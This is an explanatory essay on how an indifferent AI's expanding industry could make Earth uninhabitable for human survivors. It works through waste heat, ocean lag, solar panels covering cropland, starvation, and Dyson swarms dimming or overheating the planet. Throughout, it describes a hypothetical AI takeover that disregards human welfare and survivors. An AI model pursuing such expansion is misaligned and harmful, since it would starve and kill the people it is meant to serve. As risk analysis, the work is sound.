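Farms would probably outlast the wild food webs around them, because farmers can choose heat-tolerant crops, move seed towards the poles and protect fields from pests. Farms would still depend on pollinators, living soil and predictable rain. With 6 °C of warming, survivors would probably lose most hunting and gathering and be able to farm only at higher latitudes, with frequent crop failures. With 12 °C, field work would be dangerous during the growing season, even where crops survived.

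### Boiling the oceans

Boiling the oceans, a stock phrase for what a superhuman AI might do to Earth, is physically possible but would take far more heat than killing everyone outdoors. The oceans hold about 1.4 × 10^21 kilograms of water. Warming all of it from its average of about 4 °C to 100 °C would take 5 × 10^26 joules, and evaporating it would take another 3.2 × 10^27. The total is roughly 4 × 10^27 joules, about as much as Earth absorbs from the Sun in a thousand years. This is an underestimate because it assumes no heat escapes, and a planet near 100 °C would radiate heat to space far faster than Earth does now.

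The AI's industry would have enough fuel to boil the oceans, because their deuterium holds about 4,000 times the energy required. The obstacle is time, since an industry that released ten times as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun would need about a century to evaporate them, and longer once radiation to space is included. Keeping the planet 12 °C warmer than today would require much less, with waste heat equal to 6 to 18 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, depending on the feedbacks. The heat would kill people outdoors when the oceans were only somewhat warmer than they are now.

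Nachtrieb and Smith chose boiling as a limit for another reason. They calculate that if energy use grew by 15 percent a year, waste heat would bring the surface to 373 kelvins (100 °C), which they call the "Kelvin limit", in 67 years. Two of their choices affect this estimate.

They start from a surface at 255 kelvins, the temperature at which Earth radiates to space, but the real surface is at 288. This doubles the heat needed, to about 430 petawatts. Starting from 288 kelvins gives 220 petawatts and 62 years. Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* accounts for the greenhouse effect by adding a fixed 33 °C to the radiating temperature, which gives about 260 petawatts. The choice of method changes the heat needed by at most about a factor of two, which changes the time by less than five years at 15 percent growth.

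The growth rate matters much more. Nachtrieb and Smith take the recent 15 percent annual growth in electricity demand from AI data centres, which they say used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and apply it to all the energy humanity uses. Total energy use grew by just over 2 percent a year between 1964 and 2024, and at that rate the same limit would be more than four centuries away. Murphy gets a similar answer with 2.3 percent growth and presents it as proof that such growth can't continue.

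However, a growth rate of 15 percent is too low for an automated industry. It means doubling every 4.6 years, several times longer than the estimates for factories that need no workers. The calculation also uses the boiling point of water as its threshold, which is too high for judging whether people could survive. At 15 percent growth, the formula gives 12 °C of warming after about 46 years even without feedbacks, 16 years before the water boils.

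### How long the oceans delay the heat

These are all temperatures the planet would reach if power use stayed fixed and the climate had time to adjust. Warming takes time because the sea has to absorb heat first, and the deeper the heat gets, the longer it takes.

Wind and waves keep the top 70 metres of the ocean fairly well mixed. Warming this layer by 1 °C takes about 10^23 joules, and warming the whole ocean by 1 °C takes more than fifty times as much. If an industry of 21.5 petawatts started up overnight, the top layer would at first warm by more than 6 °C a year. If the heat spread evenly to the sea floor, the ocean would warm by about 0.12 °C a year and take centuries to approach its final temperature.

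A growing industry complicates this, since its heat keeps rising while the sea catches up. Suppose waste heat Q grows exponentially at rate g. Let C be the heat needed to warm the sea by one degree, averaged over each square metre of the globe, and let λ be the extra heat that each square metre radiates per degree of warming. The warming at any moment is then roughly

ΔT = Q / (λ + gC).

Without the ocean, the warming would be Q / λ. The ocean therefore lets industry grow larger by a factor of (λ + gC) / λ before the surface reaches a given temperature. The table expresses that factor as a delay for an industry that doubles every year. The low end of each range leaves out feedbacks and the high end includes them.

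| Depth of ocean that warms | Heat needed per degree (joules) | Delay with yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Top 70 metres | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1–2 years |
| Top 320 metres | 4.8 × 10^23 | 3–4 years |
| Full depth | 5.6 × 10^24 | 6–8 years |

The first row is probably closest to what survivors would experience. Deep water takes centuries to mix with the surface, so most of the ocean would barely warm while industry doubled every year for a few years. Land would warm faster than the sea, though the sea would slow the warming somewhat along the coasts. If industry doubled every month, the top layer would absorb a larger share of the heat but delay the warming by only four or five months.

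The ocean also delays warming, so during rapid growth the surface temperature would not yet reflect all the warming that existing industry would eventually cause. If industry doubled every year, only about a quarter to two-fifths of that warming would have occurred at any given time. If the AI stopped expanding just as the weather became alarming, the surface would keep warming for years.

### A countdown that counts something else

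Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, warn that heat will cross a critical ecological threshold much sooner, within 6.5 years. They propose treating AI's waste heat as a new planetary boundary, alongside existing ones such as climate and biodiversity.

Earth was 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming above preindustrial temperatures. The calculation uses 4.76 × 10^23 joules as the heat needed per degree, equivalent to warming the top 320 metres of the sea by that amount, so the remaining margin is 1.42 × 10^23 joules. Earth currently takes in 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, or 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year. At that rate, it would use up the margin in 6.5 years.

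But that surplus exists mainly because greenhouse gases slow the escape of the Sun's heat, and almost none of it is waste heat. Waste heat from all human energy use adds only 0.04 watts per square metre, and AI accounts for a small part of that. Today's waste heat alone would take about 225 years to fill the same margin, even if none of it escaped. Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat "currently a minor factor", but their paper's title and abstract tie the countdown to AI.

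The paper's faster scenario, in which heat from computing shortens the countdown to four or five years, is implausible because it would need an extra 200 to 430 terawatts on average, starting now, which is 10 to 20 times humanity's total energy use. The paper is also wrong that the world's ecosystems would collapse at 1.5 °C of warming. That much warming would do real harm, but the evidence for a general collapse, from simulations and fossils, concerns warming of 5 or 6 °C.

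The countdown is a rough estimate of when greenhouse warming passes 1.5 °C, and it is of no use for assessing waste heat. The idea behind it is sound only for an industry hundreds of times larger than today's.

### Would an AI keep Earth cool for its machines?

An indifferent AI's machines would tolerate far more warming than people can. James Lovelock argued instead that intelligent machines would need a cool Earth as much as living things do, and the AI might indeed want to avoid some effects of heat, such as floods, violent storms and rising seas around its ports and factories.

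A heat engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_C/T_H of its heat into work, where T_H is the temperature of its heat source and T_C that of its surroundings, both in kelvins. For a power plant that makes steam at 600 kelvins, this limit is 52 percent at today's average temperature, 50 percent with 12 °C of warming, and 45 percent with 42 °C. Warming of 12 °C would make outdoor life deadly across much of the planet, but would reduce the plant's output by about 4 percent.

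Computers would also lose little efficiency. The theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information is proportional to absolute temperature, so 12 °C of warming raises it by 4 percent. Current chips use about 100,000 times that minimum, according to Zhu and Zhu, and can run at temperatures far above those of the hottest weather. An AI that considered only these losses would eventually have reason to limit the heat, but probably not before it was lethal to people. Several AIs sharing the planet might continue past the point where a single AI would stop, because each would gain all the output of its own reactors but suffer only part of the warming's effects.

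An AI that wanted a cooler planet could move the work that produces the most heat into space. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) suggests this for AI data centres, and Part I of Zhu and Zhu's *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) describes it as a quarantine for heat. Cooling is harder in space than people tend to assume, because heat can leave only as radiation in a vacuum. Gigawatt-scale data centres would need radiators covering several square kilometres. In Part II, Zhu and Zhu doubt that computing in low orbit could grow large enough to help. Their doubt is reasonable for a human industry that pays for every launch, but weaker for one that can build its own rockets and radiators. Mines and smelters that process Earth's rock would be harder to move.

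The AI could also keep temperatures down by blocking sunlight, but this could be worse for survivors than the heat. To cancel 21.5 petawatts of waste heat, it would have to block about 18 percent of the sunlight Earth now absorbs. For 60 petawatts, it would have to block half. At 121 petawatts, Earth could stay at its present average temperature only in total darkness, which would give the machines all the cooling they needed but kill every outdoor crop.

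The AI could avoid most of this by running on solar power gathered at ground level, provided it took enough land.

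## Land and sunlight taken for solar power

An AI that wanted to double its power supply every few months would probably come to rely on sunlight, because the alternatives are too small or too slow to build. Wind and rivers can't supply enough, and coal, oil and gas would run out after a few doublings. Uranium could power a far larger industry than today's, but reactors are big and slow to build. If a reactor took three years and the industry doubled every six months, the industry would be 64 times larger when the reactor started. Fusion plants would probably be at least as slow, and fusion power is still unproven. Solar panels are small and identical, and can start producing power the morning after robots lay them.

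The AI might use oil and gas before sunlight, though. With existing equipment, oil and gas wells recover what went into building them in about six weeks, while a solar power system takes about nineteen months. An AI in a hurry would burn whatever fuel it could get while it developed panels that were quicker to make. It might leave farmland alone during the early doublings of its industry, but farmland would then disappear faster as solar power replaced the fuel.

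### How much land each doubling takes

A sunny site receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. The cheap plastic-film panels that would suit a fast-growing industry might turn a quarter of that into electricity. Dust, heat and wiring losses would take a fifth of the output, leaving 40 watts per square metre. Panels covering all 150 million square kilometres of land would then deliver 6 petawatts, or 300 times humanity's present power use. This is an overestimate, because it assumes that all land, including Antarctica, receives as much sunlight as a sunny site.

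Cropland today covers about 16 million square kilometres, an eighth of ice-free land. The table starts from an industry that already gets 20 terawatts from solar panels.

| Doublings | Power (terawatts) | Panel area (million km²) | Share of all land | Compared with today's cropland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 0.7% | 6% |
| 2 | 80 | 2 | 1.3% | 13% |
| 3 | 160 | 4 | 2.7% | 25% |
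| 4 | 320 | 8 | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 640 | 16 | 11% | 100% |
| 6 | 1,280 | 32 | 21% | 200% |
| 7 | 2,560 | 64 | 43% | 400% |
| 8 | 5,120 | 128 | 85% | 800% |

After five doublings, the panels would supply 640 terawatts and cover as much ground as all the world's crops. A typical reactor releases about 3 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, including the heat released when the electricity is used. Reactors supplying the same power would release about 1,900 terawatts of heat and eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C. Warming of 12 °C would take at least 7,000 terawatts of waste heat, which reactors would not release until almost two doublings later. An industry run on panels could therefore take all the fields before the same industry run on reactors had warmed the planet enough to make most of them deadly to work in.

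Present-day solar farms would use up land sooner. *Impacts of large-scale Sahara solar farms on global climate, vegetation cover* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists India's Bhadla Solar Park at 2.245 gigawatts on 57 square kilometres. That is 39 watts per square metre in full sun, but only about 10 on average, including nights and weak sunlight. At that average output, panels would cover as much land as crops do after three doublings. Even cells with two light-absorbing layers, at their theoretical limit of about 46 percent efficiency, would delay each milestone in the table by less than one doubling.

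Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times today's energy use, or about 60 petawatts. That is ten times what panels covering all land would supply. Only about 30 petawatts of sunlight reach the land, so most of the collectors would have to be at sea and far more efficient than today's.

### Starvation that nobody intended

Critch and Tsimerman describe in detail how people could starve because machines wanted their farmland. In their story, language models take over business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. Many people befriend the robots, and the public begins to debate whether they are conscious. Some countries grant robots legal rights, and AI systems that began as advisers to politicians later hold office.

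In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon do nearly all paid work and become the main buyers of goods. Stock markets rise while people get poorer, because most of the trade is between machines. People also become a minority of voters, so they can't vote to protect their interests.

This causes the loss of farmland and the poisonous pollution. Land earns more when it is used for panels and other equipment for machines than for crops, and more and more people cannot afford the food that is left. Their protests fail because they have no economic or political power, and most of them die within a few years after farming ends worldwide.

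In the story, no single AI seizes power, and farming ends because it doesn't pay. That makes it more plausible in one respect, because the machines can take fields before they run out of desert, just by outbidding people who have lost their income. But the story also requires farming to end almost everywhere, since one large region that kept growing food could feed many people. An indifferent AI wouldn't have to outbid anyone, and would take fields wherever they suited its panels better than other land did.

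### Would the panels go to deserts first?

Deserts get more sun than most farmland, and the Sahara receives roughly twice as much as northern Europe. But the electricity has to reach the factories, and cables and pylons take energy to make. For film panels with batteries, each watt of steady power takes about 0.37 megajoules to build if the panels stand next to the factory, 0.62 if they are 500 kilometres away, and 2.45 if they are 3,000 kilometres away.

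Suppose a factory stands among fields that get half as much sun as the nearest desert. Each watt would need twice the area of panels and local wiring, which raises the cost next to the factory to about 0.57 megajoules. A desert site about 400 kilometres away would cost the same. If the desert were closer than that, the AI would save energy by using it, and if it were farther away, the fields would be cheaper. (This leaves out winter, when fields far from the equator get much less than half the desert's sunlight.)

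Much of today's industry stands on well-farmed plains in Europe, India, eastern China and the American Midwest, so the first panels would probably go on nearby fields, which are also flat and already have roads. An industry that doubles every year has built half its factories in the past year, so most of them could be in deserts within a few years if ore and water could reach them. The AI would plausibly use deserts heavily after the first few doublings, but for its own convenience, and it would have no reason to leave nearby fields alone.

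Even if the AI used deserts first, farmers would gain little time. Deserts and other barren ground cover perhaps 20 to 28 million square kilometres, and panels would fill them between the fifth and sixth doublings. If the AI then took all forest and pasture before any cropland, it would reach cropland just before the eighth doubling. Taking land in the order most favourable to farmers would therefore delay the loss of all cropland by about three doublings, or three years if the industry doubles every year.

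The oceans have more room than the land and, at 40 watts per square metre, could supply about 14 petawatts, enough to sustain growth until between the ninth and tenth doublings. Floating panels would have to survive waves and salt, though, and a thin film made to lie on the ground for a year would not last long in a storm. Panels close to shore would be the easiest to connect, but they would shade the plankton that coastal fish depend on, so survivors there might lose their fishing even if they kept their fields.

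### How dark panels warm the planet

Solar panels are dark because any light they reflect produces no electricity. Balbi and Lingam write the extra heat, averaged over the globe, as

Q_s = (S/4) × f_s × (A − A_s),

where f_s is the share of Earth's surface under panels and A_s is the albedo of the panels. As before, S/4 is 340 watts per square metre and A, the planet's albedo, is 0.3. This heat enters the energy balance in the same place as waste heat from reactors.

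By this formula, panels that reflected nothing would absorb an extra 102 watts for each square metre they covered. Today's cropland covers 3.1 percent of Earth's surface, so panels over an equal area would add a global average of 3.2 watts per square metre. That would warm the planet by about 1 °C before climate feedbacks and 2 to 3 °C with them.

The formula overstates the effect because most of the planet's reflection happens in clouds and air above the panels. Panels change only what the ground reflects. Crops reflect about a fifth of the light that reaches them. If 200 watts reach each square metre and the panels reflect 5 percent, the extra heat is

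200 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 30 watts per square metre.

Covering all cropland with solar panels would increase the sunlight Earth absorbs by a global average of about 0.9 watts per square metre, and the warming would stay below 1 °C even with climate feedbacks. The actual increase would be slightly smaller, because air and clouds already absorb some of the light that uncovered ground reflects.

Sand reflects more sunlight than crops, so panels add more heat in deserts than on farmland. *Photovoltaic fields largely outperform afforestation efficiency in global climate change mitigation strategies* reports measurements from a dry region where bare desert reflected 38 percent of sunlight and a solar field 17 percent. A film that covered the same desert without gaps and reflected 5 percent would absorb about 66 watts per square metre more than the sand. An AI that used deserts to spare farmland would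 roughly double the warming from its panels.

Panels still heat the planet less than fuel or reactors would for the same power, but the gap is smaller than the formula suggests. Balbi and Lingam assume that panels turn all the light they absorb into usable power, though they note that real panels convert less. Panels producing 40 watts of electricity per square metre would add about 0.75 watts of extra heat per watt of electricity on farmland and 1.65 on bright desert. A reactor would add about 3 watts, less than twice the figure for panels on bright desert.

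An AI could cancel this warming by making other ground whiter. According to *Thermal emissions and climate change* (2008), the whitened ground would need to be only about a tenth of the area of the panels if the panels were 50 percent efficient. The paper also describes solar cells that would reflect most of the sunlight and could cool the planet. But reflected light produces no power, so these cells would need more land to produce the same amount. An AI that cared only about growth would have little reason to use them while the warming was slight.

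### What simulations of desert solar farms show

Climate researchers have simulated enormous solar farms in deserts, often in the Sahara, to find out whether they could supply the world's energy without disrupting the weather. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024) also uses the Sahara, because it is close to the equator and has little cloud, but cautions that no large area of Earth is uninhabited.

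Li, Kalnay and colleagues (2018), in *Climate model shows large-scale wind and solar farms...*, simulated such farms across the Sahara and found that they brought more rain and plant growth. Dark panels heat the air above them, which rises and draws in moister air that brings rain. Plants then spread, and because they are darker than sand, the ground warms further and more rain falls.

Lu and colleagues covered 20 and 50 percent of the Sahara in a model that included the atmosphere, oceans, sea ice and vegetation.

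| | 20% of the Sahara | 50% of the Sahara |
|---|---|---|
| Power (terawatts) | 91 | 218 |
| Warming in the Sahara | 1.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| Extra rain in the Sahara (mm per year) | about 37 | about 146 |
| Global warming | 0.16 °C | 0.39 °C |
| Loss of Arctic sea ice | 0.7% | 5.3% |

Even the larger increase in rain would leave much of the desert too dry to farm without irrigation, and panels would cover half of the land that received it. The Amazon would lose about as much rain as the Sahara gained, according to Western Sydney University's *Solar panels in Sahara could boost renewable energy*. In the simulations, Amazon forest declined and tropical cyclones became more active along some coasts. Survivors thousands of kilometres from any panel could therefore lose their harvests. The simulations left out Saharan dust, which fertilises the Amazon, so the damage there could be worse.

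The panels would also make some skies cloudier. Long, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale photovoltaic solar farms in the Sahara affect solar power generation potential*, studied how this would affect solar power elsewhere. pv magazine's *Covering Sahara desert with solar plants may increase cloud cover* (2024) reports that with 5 percent of the Sahara covered, the effects stayed mostly in North Africa. At 20 percent they reached southern Europe and the southern Arabian Peninsula, and at 50 percent India, northern Asia and eastern Australia, while the Americas and southern Africa became less cloudy. An AI with panels in the cloudier places would lose some power there, so it would have a selfish reason to spread its panels out, which would probably put more of them on farmland.

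Other researchers found in simulations for *Impact of Solar Panels on Global Climate* (2015) that panels cooled deserts by nearly 2 °C, while cities warmed by more than 1 °C, according to Physics Today's *Solar panels affect global climate less than greenhouse gas emissions* (2015). The cities warmed because the electricity people used there turned back into heat.

Much of the disagreement arises because the modellers represented solar panels by giving the ground an "effective albedo", the share of sunlight that panels reflect plus the share they turn into electricity. The modelled desert cools if this total is higher than the albedo of sand and warms if it is lower. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating the impacts of utility-scale photovoltaic installations*, object that the results therefore depend heavily on the efficiency the modellers assume. The method also omits the heat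 released when people use the electricity, unless the modellers add it back where the electricity is used. If Lu and colleagues left that heat out, including it would add roughly 0.1 to 0.3 °C to the 0.39 °C of global warming in their larger case.

Chen and colleagues built a model that tracks the heat of the panels and the ground separately, and applied it to existing solar farms in northwestern China. In summer, the surface was 0.9 °C cooler by day, but the air near the ground was 1.8 °C warmer, because panels shade the soil while releasing heat into the air from both faces. Survivors living beside a solar farm would feel the warmer air even if satellite images showed a cooler surface.

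Large solar farms' effect on water might matter more than their effect on temperature. Xie, Lu and colleagues simulated panels across China's Tarim Basin, excluding forests, protected areas and slopes steeper than 30 degrees, in *Large-scale photovoltaic deployment in the Taklamakan Desert could intensify regional water stress* (2026). Rain and runoff fell by more than 30 percent and soil moisture by 8.5 percent in populated areas, most of which lie along the desert's edges. According to pv magazine's *Large-scale PV could intensify water stress in China's Tarim Basin* (2026), highly efficient panels cooled the desert by up to 1.5 °C, which weakened the flow of moist air into the basin. Plants then died back, and the air became even drier.

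The film panels assumed for the land table would have an effective albedo of about 0.25 to 0.30. The Tarim team tested two cases below that range, including present-day panels at 0.19, and three above it, starting with future panels at 0.335. The cooling and drying appeared in the three higher cases, so it is hard to predict whether an AI's panels would make a given desert wetter or drier. The effects of covering larger areas are even harder to predict. Half of the Sahara is a little over a quarter of the area of today's cropland. Li and Cong (2026), in *Climate effects of photovoltaic power plant in desert*, write that researchers have not yet properly measured how the climate's response changes with the size of a solar farm.

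### How many people the remaining land could feed

An adult who eats 2,300 kilocalories a day needs about 250 kilograms of grain a year. Modern farms harvest around four tonnes of grain per hectare, enough for 16 people. A tenth of a hectare per person is realistic for a plain diet, allowing for seed, losses, and some vegetables and oil crops. People now use about a fifth of a hectare each, because much of the harvest goes to animals and fuel.

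Farming by hand without manufactured fertiliser takes much more land. A field might yield one tonne per hectare. If farmers keep a quarter for seed, lose a tenth in storage and rest a third of their land each year, about 450 kilograms per hectare remain. Each person would then need a little over half a hectare in a normal year, but one hectare is safer because harvests sometimes fail. In 1900, about 1.6 billion people lived on roughly half of today's cropland, which also suggests one hectare is cautious.

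The table uses one hectare per person. Modern farming could feed about ten times as many people on the same land.

| Doublings | Fed by hand farming if panels take cropland first | Fed by hand farming if panels spread evenly over ice-free land |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 4 | 800 million | 1.5 billion |
| 5 | none | 1.4 billion |
| 6 | none | 1.2 billion |
| 7 | none | 800 million |
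| 8 | none | 25 million |

Farming all of today's cropland by hand would feed only about 1.6 billion people. If most of humanity were still alive when the AI diverted fuel, fertiliser and machinery to its own industry, billions could starve before the AI took any fields. With those supplies, modern farming could in principle feed eight billion people on half of today's cropland, but only if they gave up most meat and biofuel.

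A small surviving population would be affected more by which land the AI took than by how much. If 800,000 people lived through the takeover, they could feed themselves by hand on 8,000 square kilometres, about a twentieth of one percent of today's cropland. Even after eight doublings, the world would still have about 30 times the farmland they needed, provided that panels spread evenly. But if machines cleared a field in early summer, the people who had planted it would lose a year's food, and they might have nothing to eat while they looked for new land.

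Survivors would lose their spare land suddenly. If the AI spread panels evenly and doubled their area every year, about 2 million square kilometres of ice-free land would remain uncovered after eight doublings, and panels would cover it about a week later. In practice, the AI would probably leave some steep, shaded or cloudy ground uncovered because panels there would produce too little. People have long farmed steep hillsides on terraces, so mountain farms might outlast those on the plains. Once the AI's industry had filled the rest of the land, it would need the oceans, reactors or space for its next doubling.

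## Collectors in space and the loss of daylight

Panels on all the world's land and sea would supply about 20 petawatts, a thousand times present power use, and an industry could reach that in ten doublings. Reactors could supply more, but Earth can lose their heat only through its surface, which has a fixed area. In space, every machine can have its own radiator, and the Sun gives off two billion times as much light as reaches Earth. An AI that kept expanding would therefore move most of its industry off the planet, even if it didn't care about keeping Earth cool.

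Companies including Google and SpaceX were planning data centres in Earth orbit in 2025 and 2026, but these projects are far too small to affect daylight. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about 3 square kilometres of solar panels if they converted a quarter of the light to electricity, and these could block at most one forty-millionth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A million such centres, supplying a petawatt, could block about 2 percent. The AI could avoid this by flying them above the line between day and night, where they would have constant sunlight and cast no shadow on the ground.

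### Taking Mercury apart

The loss of daylight becomes a serious danger once collectors surround the Sun. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how quickly machines could build a Dyson swarm, as part of a study of how a civilisation might send probes to other galaxies. The design takes its material from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and made mostly of metal. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Lightweight mirrors would focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells.

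The calculation rests on five assumptions:

- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that collectors catch reaches Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power throws material into space, at about nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into refining or is lost.
- Half of the material is suitable for collectors.
- Turning rock into a working collector in orbit takes five years.

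Each new collector sends back power that launches material for more. Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. In one year, a square metre of collector gathers enough energy to launch the material for about 135 more, so the five-year wait before a new collector starts working is what limits growth. With that wait, the swarm doubles about every eight months. An AI that already ran a large industry on Earth could save about seven years by starting with a thousand square kilometres of panels.

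Because of the five-year wait, Mercury would also be gone well before Earth lost its daylight. When the last rock left the planet, less than 1 percent of the swarm would be in place. Assuming that collectors spread evenly and didn't shade one another, the swarm would intercept about 2 percent of the Sun's light four years before completion, 14 percent two years before, and 37 percent one year before. Survivors with a telescope would have years of warning, but most of the dimming would happen in about the last two years.

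The design's greatest weakness is heat at the mining site. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman points out that Mercury's surface would have to radiate away the waste heat from launching and refining. If the Sun's whole output were released there as heat, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvins, and no known material stays solid much above 4,000. Even if each joule spent on lifting released only one joule of heat, a more generous assumption than in the original design, removing the whole planet would take about 850 years with the surface at 2,000 kelvins, near the melting point of iron and rock. At 1,000 kelvins, it would take about 13,600 years.

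Thinner collectors would avoid much of this delay. The asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, but spreading half of it over the same sphere would provide 28 grams per square metre. Removing that much material from Mercury would take about 10 years at 2,000 kelvins or 160 at 1,000. Asteroid mines would be easier to cool because they would be spread out, but they would receive less sunlight. A swarm within decades is therefore plausible, but the 31-year figure depends on machinery that would melt in the final years. If heat limited the mining, the swarm would grow at a steady pace towards the end, and daylight would fade over decades instead of two years.

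### Dark but not frozen

Collectors in a swarm that use their power on the spot, for example to run computers, have to radiate it away again as heat, as *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains. They can't store much of it either, because the Sun's output would soon heat the swarm until it came apart. This complicates some descriptions of a completed swarm, in which Earth's surface freezes within months because no sunlight gets through.

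Suppose the swarm lies inside Earth's orbit and radiates evenly in all directions. The same power then flows outwards as before, and Earth still receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, all of it as infrared. Ground, sea, cloud and ice absorb nearly all infrared at these wavelengths, so hardly any is reflected. Averaged over the globe, Earth absorbs 340 watts per square metre and warms until it radiates the same amount:

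T = (340 / σ)^(1/4) ≈ 278 kelvins, or about 5 °C.

A surface temperature of 5 °C is 10 °C colder than today's average. The greenhouse effect would add much less warmth than it does now, because it depends on air that lets sunlight in and holds infrared back. Here the incoming energy would also be infrared, and the upper air would absorb part of it before it reached the ground. If the planet reflected even 5 percent of the incoming energy, it would be 3 or 4 °C colder. The surface temperature could therefore differ from 5 °C by several degrees, but the tropics would probably stay above freezing.

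The sky would be as dark as on a moonless night. A swarm at Mercury's distance would have a temperature of about 630 kelvins, too cool to glow visibly. People could go outdoors in warm clothes but couldn't grow crops there. These conditions match the second grade of habitability.

Earth would be much colder if less of the heat came its way. The table applies the same formula to smaller shares.

| Heat reaching Earth, compared with an evenly radiating swarm | Average temperature |
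|---|---|
| All | 5 °C |
| Two-thirds | −22 °C |
| Half | −39 °C |
| A quarter | −76 °C |
| A tenth | −117 °C |

An AI might aim its radiators north and south, away from the plane in which the planets orbit, to keep its machines from heating one another. It might also export energy, for instance by beaming it to other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful power, and if all of that power left the solar system, Earth would get the two-thirds in the second row. Mirrors that reflected sunlight away would be worst, because they would block the light and radiate almost no heat to Earth. The freezing account is therefore right about some swarms, but it leaves out the heat from the most obvious kind, which uses the energy for computing in the same place it collects it.

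The first collectors might warm Earth. Mercury's orbit is tilted by 7 degrees from Earth's, so collectors that stayed close to that orbit would rarely pass in front of the Sun as seen from Earth. Earth would keep nearly all its sunlight and also receive the collectors' waste heat. If the collectors caught 5 percent of the Sun's output and radiated it evenly, they would add 17 watts per square metre to Earth's heat, enough to warm the planet by 5 °C before climate feedbacks. The loss of sunlight would outweigh this heating only when collectors spread to orbits at other angles.

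### How much dimming would freeze the planet

For a swarm that blocks sunlight without sending heat back, the best evidence comes from research on "snowball Earth", a state in which ice covers all the oceans. Ice reflects sunlight, so as it spreads the planet absorbs less heat and more ice forms. Below a certain level of sunlight, the ice doesn't stop before the equator. (Under an infrared swarm this feedback would largely disappear, because ice absorbs infrared about as well as water does.)

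In *The transition from the present-day climate to a modern Snowball Earth*, Voigt and Marotzke (2009) abruptly reduced sunlight in a detailed model of the atmosphere and oceans with today's continents.

| Sunlight left | Time until ice covered the oceans |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 14 years |
| 25% | 20 years |
| 50% | 37 years |
| 75% | 109 years |
| 87% | 285 years |
| 91% | 480 years |
| 94% | Not within 1,000 years |

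In a newer simulation, described in *Climate and ocean circulation changes toward a modern snowball Earth* (Obase, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the oceans froze over after about 1,330 years with 94 percent of today's sunlight. With 96 percent, they hadn't frozen after 2,000 years, though the ice was still changing slowly. Earlier models put the threshold lower, at between 89.5 and 92 percent. Together, the models suggest that permanently losing roughly 6 to 10 percent of sunlight would eventually freeze the planet. Both simulations used preindustrial levels of carbon dioxide, so a world with more of it would probably need somewhat deeper shade to freeze.

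Farming would suffer at much smaller losses of sunlight. Blocking 2 percent would remove nearly 5 watts per square metre. Assuming the same feedbacks used earlier for waste heat, this would eventually cool the planet by about 4 °C, and much of today's northern farmland would then have too short a growing season.

A swarm that doubled every eight months would go from 6 percent coverage to complete darkness in less than three years, long before the oceans could freeze in response to the early dimming. The relevant case is therefore sudden darkness. Marotzke and Botzet (2007) simulated this in *Present-day and ice-covered equilibrium states in a comprehensive climate model* by switching the Sun almost completely off. Within about five years, the average temperature over nearly all land was −20 °C or lower. The tropical oceans stayed mostly open until about year 10, because rising deep water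 brought up heat, and ice covered every ocean by year 15. Land temperatures then fell below −100 °C almost everywhere.

In the model, turning the Sun back on at year 12, when ice covered two-thirds of the ocean, melted nearly all the ice in 25 years. When the Sun returned after year 19, the ice stayed because it reflected too much light. The model couldn't simulate sea ice thicker than about 8 metres, which adds some uncertainty to both results. Survivors under a non-radiating swarm could probably live outdoors on tropical coasts for a few years, but after that they would need sealed, heated shelters.

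### Collectors beyond Earth's orbit

A swarm outside Earth's orbit would not block sunlight, but it would heat the planet from every side. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated the temperature of a sphere made of solar cells and its effect on Earth. A complete sphere would warm the planet by about 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

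A rough calculation supports Peters's figure of 140 °C of warming for a sphere just beyond Earth's orbit. Each square metre of the shell would receive about 1,360 watts from the Sun and radiate the same amount outwards, so its temperature would be close to 400 kelvins. Semiz and Ogur (2015) explain in *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* that Earth is cooler at the same distance because its surface is four times as large as the disc that catches sunlight, whereas the sphere receives and emits heat over equal areas. A black shell would also radiate inwards, adding about 1,360 watts to the 238 watts of sunlight that each square metre of Earth absorbs now. Without any greenhouse effect, Earth would settle at about 410 kelvins, about 120 °C above today's surface temperature. With today's greenhouse effect, the warming would be about 175 °C. Peters's figure lies between the two, and no one could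 live outdoors at any of these temperatures.

Peters also describes a smaller swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would cover 22 percent of a sphere at that distance, use 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, and turn 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity, while warming Earth by less than 3 °C. But panels with two black faces would radiate about half their heat inwards, which would warm Earth by 8 to 10 °C before feedbacks, based on the energy balance. To keep the warming under 3 °C, the inner faces would have to radiate at most about a fifth as well as a black surface. This fits Peters's design, which has a grey material on the inside and a black one on the outside to keep the cells cool.

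An indifferent AI would have no reason to choose such panels for Earth's sake, and panels with two black faces would produce more electricity because their cells would stay cooler. According to pv magazine, Peters concluded that a sphere beyond Earth's orbit would not endanger life, but that could be true only of a partial sphere. Even according to the study's abstract, the warming would require a way of controlling the planet's temperature.

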